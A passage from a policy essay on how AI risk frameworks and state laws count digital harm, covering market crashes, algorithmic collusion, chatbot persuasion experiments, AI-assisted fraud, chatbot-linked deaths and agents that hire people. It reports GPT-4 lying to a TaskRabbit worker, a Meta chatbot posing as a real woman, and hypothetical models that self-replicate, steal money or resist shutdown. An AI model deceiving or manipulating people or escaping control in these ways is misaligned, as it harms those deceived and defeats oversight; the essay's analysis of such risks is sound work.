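### Should severity thresholds exclude share values?

These distinctions mostly support California and New York's decision to exclude lost share value from property damage. If a country's listed companies are worth $60 trillion, a fall of less than 0.002% in their average share price is enough to pass a $1 billion threshold. Without the exclusion, harmless price moves could count as catastrophes whenever a law's other conditions were met.

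Counting falls in share value can also count the same harm twice. If an attack destroys $400 million of a company's data, the company's shares may lose $400 million in value because investors have noticed the damage. Adding the two figures would give $800 million, twice the actual damage.

Some falls in price aren't damage. In January 2025 the chip company Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model. Shareholders lost money, but the release of a better product is not a disaster. SB 53 would exclude this case anyway because of its condition about conduct, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't define "economic damage", so the term might include it.

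The best objection to the exclusion is that the state laws may also leave out the real losses that follow a crash. The exclusion would do little harm if the laws counted those losses. But most of them are lost jobs, income and lending, and it is doubtful whether any of these counts as damage to property. In the version of the example with a $300 billion recession, the laws would exclude the fall in share prices as a paper loss, and might also exclude the losses from the recession because nobody owned what was lost.

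An AI system could also steal through the stock market. Suppose it posts a false report, buys shares from frightened pensioners at half price and sells them an hour later for a profit of $2 billion. If it had taken the same money from their bank accounts, the loss would clearly count. Because it used the market, a developer's lawyer could argue that the victims lost only equity value, even though they had sold their shares and their loss was permanent.

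It therefore seems right to exclude paper losses that nobody has been forced to realize, but wrong to exclude all harm that occurs through share prices. A better rule would count money lost in fraudulent or forced sales, and the cost of failed firms and interrupted lending. This rule would be slower to apply, because investigators can look up a price immediately but need months to estimate the damage from a recession. The delay matters much more for an incident report due within 15 days than for a capability threshold, which a developer applies before any incident has happened.

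### AI agents in markets

The programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules. Financial firms now use much more capable systems, but the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026) found little evidence of generative AI trading fully autonomously. The board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reported that firms were exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare orders. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix has no column for the kind of agent that would also place those orders.

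The same month, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, similarly told other central bankers in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank also expects the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", as firms deploy more advanced AI.

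The main worry is that many agents will do the same thing at once. A market can work well even if individual traders are foolish, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this depends on the mistakes being independent. If a thousand funds use agents built on one model, and it misreads a piece of news, they may all sell together. The Financial Stability Board warns that shared models, data or infrastructure could worsen market stress in this way.

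The Bank of England is running simulations to measure the danger of herding before it appears, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Breeden reported that it is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to study which features of an agent's design make herding more likely. The findings matter for safety policy. A regulator could restrict a harmful design, but could do much less about agents that sell together because they have all read the same bad news correctly.

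AI agents used by consumers, not just those used by traders, may cause financial disruption. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record an expert group's discussion of how AI tools could change customers' behaviour at scale. For example, if millions of people let AI assistants manage their savings, and the assistants all moved money out of the same bank one afternoon, they could cause a bank run without anyone making a trade.

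Regulators disagree about how much human approval can help. In its final guidance in October, the Financial Stability Board told firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The Board also dropped earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to keep a person in the loop for every action. These positions are compatible if firms require approval only for unusually large or risky trades. But the selling in May 2010 took minutes, and a person who had to approve each step would probably have responded too late or had too little time to judge well.

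No regulator seems to have publicly traced a market crash to an AI agent's trading. The closest real event came in May 2023, when a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on Twitter and the S&P 500 dipped by about 0.3% before officials denied the story. The drop was smaller than the one after the 2013 tweet, and prices recovered just as fast.

### Collusion without an agreement

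Trading algorithms can also do harm slowly, by learning not to compete. Early evidence comes from a simulation by Calvano and colleagues (2020), in which algorithms repeatedly set prices for competing shops. Each used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions, keeps a running estimate of how profitable each one is, and increasingly picks the best. Although the programs could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, they settled on prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, which made price cuts unprofitable.

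The newest results show that pricing algorithms can learn to collude quickly, but not reliably. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulated two identical firms that saw only market prices and their own profits. A more modern algorithm could reach collusion within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of the simulations, the learned punishments were strong enough to make a one-round price cut unprofitable. In the rest, a firm could still have gained by undercutting its rival. Completing 50,000 rounds would take more than five years for a shop that changes prices once an hour, but about 14 hours for a program that changes them every second.

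Dou and colleagues (2025) studied the question in financial markets. Their simulated traders were algorithms with private information about an asset's value. Normally each would rush to trade on that information, which pushes the price towards the true value. The algorithms instead learned to trade less aggressively, so prices moved less and the informed traders could keep profiting at other people's expense. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes two ways this came about. One was the threat of punishment, which worked only when prices were not too efficient and the traders' information advantage was not too large. The other, which the study calls "artificial stupidity", was a shared bias in how the algorithms learned, which led all of them to avoid aggressive trading. This second kind persisted even in efficient markets, and it is harder for the law to deal with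 because there is no agreement or threat to find.

Dealers may do something similar. They earn the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices. According to *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), Cont and Xiong (2024) found that simulated dealers with learning algorithms settled on wider spreads than competition would produce.

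All these results come from simulations, and real markets have more participants and noise. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, notes that some earlier findings disappear when the researchers add noise. It also suggests that better learners may collude less in some cases, because a program that explores more widely is more likely to discover that undercutting is profitable. It is too early to say whether capable AI agents would make the problem better or worse.

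If collusion did occur, the harm could be large and almost invisible. Suppose it cost investors an extra half a cent per share in a market where 10 billion shares change hands each day. Investors would lose $50 million a day, or $1 billion every 20 trading days. Most of this would be a transfer to the dealers. There would be no crash, no broken rule that anyone could easily identify, and nothing resembling the single incident that American state laws require.

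### Circuit breakers

The five-second pause in 2010 came from a small circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading automatically when prices move too far. The rule for the whole American stock market didn't stop trading that day, because after 2:30 p.m. it required a 20% fall in the Dow, which fell by only about 9%. Within weeks, the SEC's chair said the agency was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual stocks. Under today's market-wide rule, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The 7% limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

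A pause stops trading programs from reacting to one another. It gives people time to check whether anything about the companies has changed, and if nothing has, they have a good reason to buy. But a badly designed circuit breaker can make a fall worse. In January 2016, China introduced one that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. Investors rushed to sell before the limit locked them in, the market closed early twice in four days, and the authorities abandoned the rule.

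Few other digital systems can be monitored, paused and corrected as easily as a stock exchange. An exchange can monitor every order it receives and use a simple number, the price, to detect when something is wrong. It can pause trading without destroying anything, since the shares still exist, and cancel the worst trades afterwards. NotPetya, by contrast, passed through no central point where someone could have stopped it. CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty update, but it could not restart the computers that had already crashed. A hospital that shuts down its record system to contain an attack causes some of the harm it is trying to prevent.

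Markets recover quickly from flash crashes partly because they are designed to, so their recovery is little evidence of how easily other digital harm could be reversed. Market safeguards also have gaps. Circuit breakers did not prevent Knight's losses, because most of the 154 stocks did not move far or fast enough to trigger them. They would not stop collusion either, because prices would look normal. Breeden has asked whether markets also need a kill switch that could limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

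Circuit breakers could also help with reporting. A market-wide halt is public and has an exact time, so a law could require a developer to report any halt it learns its model helped cause. Nobody would first have to decide how much of the fall in share prices was real.

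## Harm through persuasion

Persuasion is the hardest kind of purely digital influence to measure, because there is no equivalent of stock prices to check for signs that someone has tampered with what a population believes. Experiments clearly show that chatbots can change people's opinions and some of their small decisions, but they provide much less evidence about harm. The best-documented cases of harm involve fraud and a few disputed deaths, not politics.

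### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion gives relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to reject them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

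Suppose a company uses a chatbot to get customers to move their savings into its fund. Comparing the fund's fees with its rivals' would be rational persuasion. Telling an anxious customer that good parents don't gamble with their children's future would be manipulation, even if nothing in the message is false. Inventing a guaranteed return would be deception.

Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, also distinguish between harm from the process of manipulation and harm from its outcome. They hold that the process is always harmful, even when the manipulation fails, because it disregards a person's ability to decide. The outcome may also be harmful, for example if the person loses their savings. Risk frameworks mostly count harmful outcomes. The EU's AI Act, for instance, bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to.

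Other definitions require secrecy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective that is hidden from them. A chatbot that openly tries to frighten a smoker into quitting might be manipulative under the first definition but not under this one.

Whichever definition a framework adopts, cases will be hard to count because the harm depends on the victim's own decision. A company hit by ransomware knows it didn't choose to lose its files, but a voter who changes sides after talking to a chatbot did make a choice, and might have done so anyway. The average effect is also small. If conversations change one vote in a hundred, researchers can detect this by comparing large groups, but they can't tell which votes the conversations changed.

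Legitimate speakers such as candidates, charities and health agencies use the same means to change minds, so a framework that counted every changed mind as harm would count ordinary politics as harmful. Checking facts only partly helps to tell harmful persuasion from legitimate persuasion. AIhub quotes David Rand, a senior author on two large studies of AI persuasion, as saying that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

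### How far chatbots change opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment. Almost 77,000 British adults rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political statement, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and then rated the statement again. The researchers had told the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. On average, participants moved 9.4 points further towards that position than people who had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

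Opinions about presidential candidates change less. Before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 people chat with a model that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, the chats raised support for the candidate the model argued for by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, while political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), so the effect didn't depend on hiding that purpose.

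Not every study finds that chatbots are more persuasive than older methods. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared two Claude models with videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. Across two experiments with more than 10,000 people, the chatbots were about as persuasive as the videos.

Newer models have done better against skilled persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with laypeople, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI models did.

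The advantage seems to come from volume. The models replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted well how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true. People who received more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

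The 2025 experiment supports this. Telling models to use facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. With the instruction to use facts and evidence, only 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, down from 78%. But telling another model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. The conversations are hard to classify because they look like rational persuasion, but a listener who can't tell which claims are false can't weigh them well.

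The effects fade, and the longest follow-up found that most had disappeared:

| Experiment | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 707 issues | 9.4 points on average | 36% to 42% after one month, for GPT-4o |
| Lin and colleagues, presidential candidates | 2 to 3 points | About a third after one month |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | 13 points | 5 points after five weeks |
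| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against experts | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

The immigration figures are increases in the share of people who supported a policy, while the others are average movements along a scale, so their sizes are not strictly comparable. The rate of decay matters more here because it means a campaign would do best to hold its conversations just before polling day, when opponents and journalists also have the least time to respond.

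### From opinions to actions

A changed opinion does little harm until someone acts on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A short conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

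The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures. The conversations increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause, but changed opinions mainly among people who didn't. A safety test that measures only opinions could therefore miss a model that is unusually good at getting sympathisers to act, an ability that someone trying to start a riot would need.

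The evidence on whether AI can persuade people to donate money is mixed. In the study of expert persuaders, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found no effect on real-money decisions. Its participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after talking to ChatGPT, another person or nobody. These results may not conflict, because Claude had instructions to win donations, while ChatGPT's role was to give advice.

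Akbulut and colleagues studied topics on which a bad choice can cause harm. Their 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, and others read one-sided information cards. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with one group. They gave it a hidden goal for another group but told it not to deceive anyone.

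In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt appeared in 30.3% of the first group's replies and 8.8% of the second group's, although nobody had asked for them in the second group. But the more manipulative model was usually no more effective, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. The share of manipulative replies may therefore be a fair measure of harm as a process, but it predicts outcomes poorly.

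The results also varied by subject and country, and a single persuasion score for a model would hide these differences. In finance, people who talked to the model were more likely than those who read the cards to change their investment choice and to stake a small bonus on it. In health, the model changed some beliefs but had no significant effect on behaviour. People in India responded differently from people in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure.

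The funds and supplements were fictitious, and the investment bonus was worth about a dollar. Researchers can't ethically cause severe harm to find out whether a model could, so experiments like this can only show the first steps towards such harm.

### Persuasion as a frontier risk in Shanghai

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists persuasion and manipulation among seven frontier risks, alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It places models in green, yellow or red zones for each risk. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and a red one should not be released or developed further. In July 2025, most of the 18 models evaluated were in the yellow zone for persuasion, while none had reached it for cyberattacks.

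The yellow ratings are good evidence that models are persuasive, but not that persuasion is more dangerous than hacking, because the lines for the two risks measure different things. The laboratory treats a significant shift in opinion as successful persuasion and manipulation, which is a low bar. Its cyber tests required models to break into systems. About a year later, OpenAI gave its Astra model the highest danger rating for hacking.

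The 2026 update to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues) tested how well models persuade other models. Newer reasoning models were much better at it than earlier ones, and training designed to counter manipulation reduced the shift in opinion by up to 62%. Such tests are inexpensive and put nobody at risk. They are relevant to AI agents that negotiate or shop for people, but a model changing its answer is weak evidence of what a voter would do.

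### A one-point shift in an election

A simple calculation shows what separates a survey result from a stolen election:

change in the gap = 2 × voters × reach × shift × persistence

Reach is the share of voters who have a persuasive conversation. Shift is the share of those voters who change sides, and persistence is the fraction of that change that remains on polling day. The factor of 2 is needed because each voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

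Suppose 10 million people vote and the winner leads by 50,000. Chatbots reach 20% of voters and shift 1% of them, and a third of the change lasts:

2 × 10,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.01 × ⅓ ≈ 13,300 votes

That is about a quarter of the margin, which is not enough to change the result. But it is almost 25 times the 537 votes that decided Florida, and therefore the presidency, in 2000.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

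| Input | Low value | High value | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.9% | 50% | 600 to 33,300 votes |
| Shift | 0.025% | 1.5% | 300 to 20,000 votes |
| Persistence | 14% | 100% | 5,600 to 40,000 votes |

The low figure for reach comes from an advertisement that Chen and colleagues ran on Meta's platforms, offering people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages. The high figure is a guess at the reach of a very popular assistant that slanted its answers. The low figure for persistence comes from the longest follow-up in the experiments, and the high figure assumes that the conversation takes place the day before the vote.

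The figures for shift start from the effect of about 2.5 points in the presidential study, on the generous assumption that each point means one voter in a hundred changing sides. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a survey effect would remain in real life, where people aren't paid for their attention. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%.

The gap changes by about six votes with every input at its low value and by 150,000, three times the margin, with every input at its high value. The shift is the least-known input because nobody can count the votes that conversations change. Reach varies about as widely, but a company that runs a chatbot can count its conversations. The experts' range also may not apply to chatbots, because they were judging online video advertisements.

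This uncertainty can reverse conclusions about cost. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. But they assumed that chatbots would keep their full survey effect and advertisements only 1% of theirs. If advertisements kept 14%, the median answer, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Chatbots would also be hard to scale. The researchers estimated that advertising their chatbot to 130 million Americans would yield about 57,000 votes. These calculations also leave out opposing campaigns, which can use chatbots too.

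### AI-assisted fraud

Fraud is easier to count because money leaves someone's account. In its report on 2025, the FBI counted scams involving AI separately for the first time and recorded 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The average loss was about $40,000. PPC Land puts all losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre at $20.9 billion across about a million complaints, or roughly $21,000 each. AI was therefore involved in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

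The FBI's figure covers complaints that refer to AI, but it doesn't show that the frauds would have failed without AI, since some victims might have believed an ordinary forged letter. It probably also misses many cases, because a person deceived by a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the bureau accepts the total may be too low. Many fraud victims also tell nobody. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) contrasts $15.9 billion in reported scams of all kinds with estimates of more than $500 billion a year.

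There is some direct evidence that AI can make fraud more effective. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a small experiment in which participants chatted for a week with a human and with a language model, both using romance scammers' methods. At the end, 46% complied with the model's request and 18% with the human's. Participants also trusted the model more, although they were good at identifying it as the AI when asked afterwards.

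The FBI's total is close to California's $1 billion threshold, but it comes from thousands of separate frauds, so the law's "single incident" condition would exclude it whatever its size. Most of the money was also transferred from victims to criminals rather than destroyed.

### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Several families claim that a chatbot contributed to a relative's death. If they are right, purely digital influence has led to physical harm, even though the chatbot controlled no machinery and compromised no computer system.

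The clearest chain of events is in a case Reuters reported in August 2025. A 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive difficulties after a stroke set out to meet a Meta AI chatbot that had told him it was a real woman and given him an address. He fell on the way and later died of his injuries. The messages and the fall are documented, and he probably would not have made the journey without the messages.

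Cause is much harder to establish in cases of suicide. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, alleging that its chatbots had drawn him into a harmful emotional dependence. Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court did not decide whether the chatbots caused his death. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies causing his death and argued in court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards.

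In a lawsuit filed in December 2025, the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her son's paranoid beliefs about her before he killed her and himself. She was not the user, and the alleged harm did not depend on any decision she made, so no one can argue that she was free to ignore the chatbot.

In these lawsuits, the deaths and the long conversations are established, and the complaints quote some of the messages. The families allege that the person would have lived without the chatbot, but this has not been established. People in distress may turn to a chatbot because they are already in danger, and a few may be alive because of what it told them.

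The number of users makes this harder still. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Roughly 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of the 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the rate by 1%, 720 more people would die each year, far more than the 50 deaths in California's definition of a catastrophe. Investigators examining cases one at a time could not detect that increase, or a decrease of the same size.

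A capability threshold would probably not have prevented the deaths in these cases, because the alleged danger is that a chatbot is always available and tends to agree with its user, and neither requires a rare skill. Rules for consumer products may address this danger better. California's SB 243, for instance, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

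### Monitoring and thresholds

OpenAI prefers to handle persuasion by monitoring its models after release, while Google DeepMind has an exploratory capability threshold for it. Monitoring can expose fake accounts and identify users whose messages suggest they are in crisis. It can also measure how many people a model's output reaches, which no test before release can do.

But monitoring works poorly when each conversation looks innocent. A romance scam consists mostly of friendly chat, and *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) reports that popular safety filters detected none of the scam dialogues in the week-long experiment. The company also can't see what users do after a conversation, so it may know that a million of them asked about an election without knowing how they voted.

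The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot see how people use it. In the 2025 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model then picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. The second model was a version of GPT-4o trained through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI could in principle have noticed this attempt. Someone who used an open model for both jobs would leave no such trace. Open models accounted for about a third of use in late 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, according to data cited by Liu and colleagues.

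A developer can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, so testing before release is its only chance to stop a dangerous open model. The test would have to include the kind of tuning that Hackenburg and colleagues did, or it would underestimate how persuasive users can make the model. A threshold set at today's level of persuasiveness would still do little, because small models that anyone can run have already reached it. A threshold makes more sense for the power to persuade almost anyone, which OpenAI's first framework rated Critical. Ordinary scams and influence operations fall below that threshold and would still require monitoring.

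Some protection against AI persuasion doesn't depend on the developer. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning before a conversation made people harder to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade also made it less persuasive. Disclosing only that it is an AI may not be enough, since Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as a person or an AI. Scammers won't disclose their intent, but a bank or an election authority can give people the general warning. The warning would probably reduce the effect without eliminating it, since the voters in Lin's study knew what the chatbot was trying to do and still shifted their views.

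## Whether to keep the physical-digital line, and what could replace it

A framework can draw the line between physical and digital means, as the agent efficacy matrix does, or between physical and non-physical harm, as SB 53 does in its trigger for reporting a loss of control. An argument for one line may not support the other. For example, the finality of death is a reason to give extra weight to lethal harm, but not to worry less about AI systems without bodies, since they can also cause deaths.

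The first premise of the undercounting argument, that some frameworks weigh physical influence more heavily, is true of only a few provisions. But even a minor provision can matter a lot if it determines what officials find out. Because of California's injury condition, which is only a few words long, OpenAI had no clear duty to report the Hugging Face breach. This gap matters even though frameworks give weight to digital influence elsewhere. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to a model for its hacking ability, and SB 53 counts intangible property. The other two premises are more contested.

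### Can digital action do as much harm?

People who doubt the second premise can point to physical bottlenecks. Someone who wants to build a chemical weapon needs ingredients, equipment and a place to work, and suppliers, neighbours or the police may notice at any stage. An AI system can write instructions in seconds, but it can't speed up the delivery of chemicals. On this view, frameworks should focus most on systems that can do the physical work themselves, because other systems leave defenders more time.

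Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) accept part of this in their University of California, Berkeley report, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They write that a novice's access to weapons knowledge may look tolerable if the novice has almost no chance of getting the materials. They still recommend a conservative threshold for such knowledge, because reliable estimates of the risk don't exist.

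Many digital attacks have no such bottleneck. Copying a program costs almost nothing, whereas a second robot costs about as much to build as the first. NotPetya reached companies around the world without anyone shipping anything. Defenders can copy software too, so a patch may spread as fast as an attack, but only after someone has found the flaw and written the patch.

Physical bottlenecks can also slow defenders. Raman and colleagues point out that new physical defences against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks are often harder, costlier and slower to build than software patches, so they suggest it may make sense to draw a firm line earlier for these weapons than for hacking. This is a fair reason to treat weapons more strictly, but it depends on how ready the defences are, not on whether the harm is physical. A patch can't make stolen medical records secret again,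 so the same reasoning could justify an early threshold for models that are unusually good at stealing them.

### AI agents that hire people

An AI system can also get physical work done by paying someone. RentAHuman, an online marketplace that appeared in 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks and hire people to do them. Semafor reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) includes a photograph of someone in central Budapest holding a sign that reads "An AI hired me for this job".

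Some agents have had more lasting authority. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude managed real employees at a San Francisco store and fired one.

An agent that cannot observe a physical task still needs to know whether the person it hired did it. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and recorded which of 11 kinds of evidence workers were asked to provide. To prove they finished a task, workers may have to reveal their location, post publicly or send new evidence at later checks. A hired person can therefore give an agent information about the physical world as well as carry out tasks in it.

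So far the market is small. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but there is little work for them. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), the site had 539,000 registered workers and only 303 active listings on 20 February 2026, about one for every 1,800 workers, though one listing can be for several workers. People can also post jobs through the website, so a listing doesn't prove that an AI agent is hiring.

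A WIRED reporter who offered to work for AI agents at $5 an hour had earned nothing after two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. No agents responded to his offer. When he applied for jobs himself, an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic for a start-up, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

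An AI system can get people to act for it by deceiving them instead of paying them. In a 2023 safety test that OpenAI described when it released GPT-4, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. That worker acted only online, but the Meta chatbot that gave a New Jersey man an address got him to leave his house.

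These cases show that an agent doesn't need a body to cause physical action. They are much weaker evidence that it could cause large-scale physical harm this way. A courier who delivers beer may refuse to deliver a canister of gas, and can call the police. An agent might avoid this by splitting a dangerous job into harmless-looking errands for several people, but none of these cases involved this tactic.

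Platforms could screen such jobs, but someone has to be responsible if they don't. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no legal identity. The contract must therefore belong to the agent's developer, the company that owns the account, or the platform, but which of them is not yet settled in law.

### Why an injury is a late warning

An AI system that escaped its developer's control would probably also act digitally first. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 40 safety tests, lists the main dangers of losing control. An agent could copy itself to other systems, acquire money or computing power, or resist attempts to shut it down, and none of these steps injures anyone.

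Suppose a model copies itself to outside servers, steals $5 million and uses the money to rent more computers. A month later it disables a hospital's records, and a patient dies. Under SB 53's loss-of-control clause, the developer doesn't have to report anything until the patient is harmed. By then the model may be running in hundreds of places.

Raman and colleagues treat self-replication as a possible red line for autonomous models, but they want the threshold set several levels earlier to leave a margin of safety. The same reasoning applies to incident triggers. An early trigger produces more false alarms, but regulators can tolerate more of them because a report is much less disruptive than a halt in development.

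### Small harms that build up

The second premise can hold even if no single event is enormous. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could lead to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In the "decisive" version, one abrupt event causes this, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In the "accumulative" version, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes a collapse. The efficacy matrix, which Kasirzadeh later co-wrote, cannot represent this kind of build-up.

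The paper illustrates the accumulative version with a scenario set in 2040. Years of manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and lost rights have left societies divided and economies unstable. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets collapse, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Many of the earlier harms would have fallen below a catastrophe threshold, and most were not physical. But the blackout escalates because of them, so even someone who cares only about deaths has reason to track such harms.

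The scenario illustrates such a collapse but doesn't show that it is likely. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. But the pandemic also showed that societies can recover from a very large shock. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that small harms can add up to a catastrophe short of extinction.

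Another objection is that thresholds cannot manage slow social change. If trust in elections declines over ten years, there is no particular day when it crosses a threshold and no single model for a developer to withhold. Every developer could pass every test while the decline continued. The UK government seems to agree. Its *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) covers only acute risks, meaning events that need an emergency response. The government handles chronic risks, which erode the economy or way of life more gradually, through a separate process because the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for them. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* includes disinformation.

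The objection is right about thresholds, and Kasirzadeh's proposal doesn't rely on them alone. It combines central control of the most advanced AI with a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole system. These bodies would need data on small incidents, which official records omit if reporting requires an injury. A good response to accumulation is therefore to collect more reports, without making the threshold for catastrophe so low that it covers everything.

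A framework also has to connect acute and chronic risks. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the departments responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, make it worse. A company could do the same by asking, for example, whether years of convincing fakes would make people ignore a genuine warning during an attack.

### Is physical harm worse?

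The third premise is that being physical is not what makes a harm serious. One objection is that nobody can undo a death, while a company can restore a deleted database from a backup and a bank can refund stolen money.

This is a good argument for giving extra weight to deaths, but not to physical harm in general, because whether a harm can be undone doesn't depend on whether it is physical. A factory can usually replace a wrecked machine, but nobody can make leaked medical records private again. Li and colleagues observe that a filter can stop a chatbot's harmful sentence, but can't undo an agent's action once the agent has deleted a file, sent an email or made a payment. They overstate this a little, because a backup can sometimes restore the file and a bank can sometimes reverse the payment.

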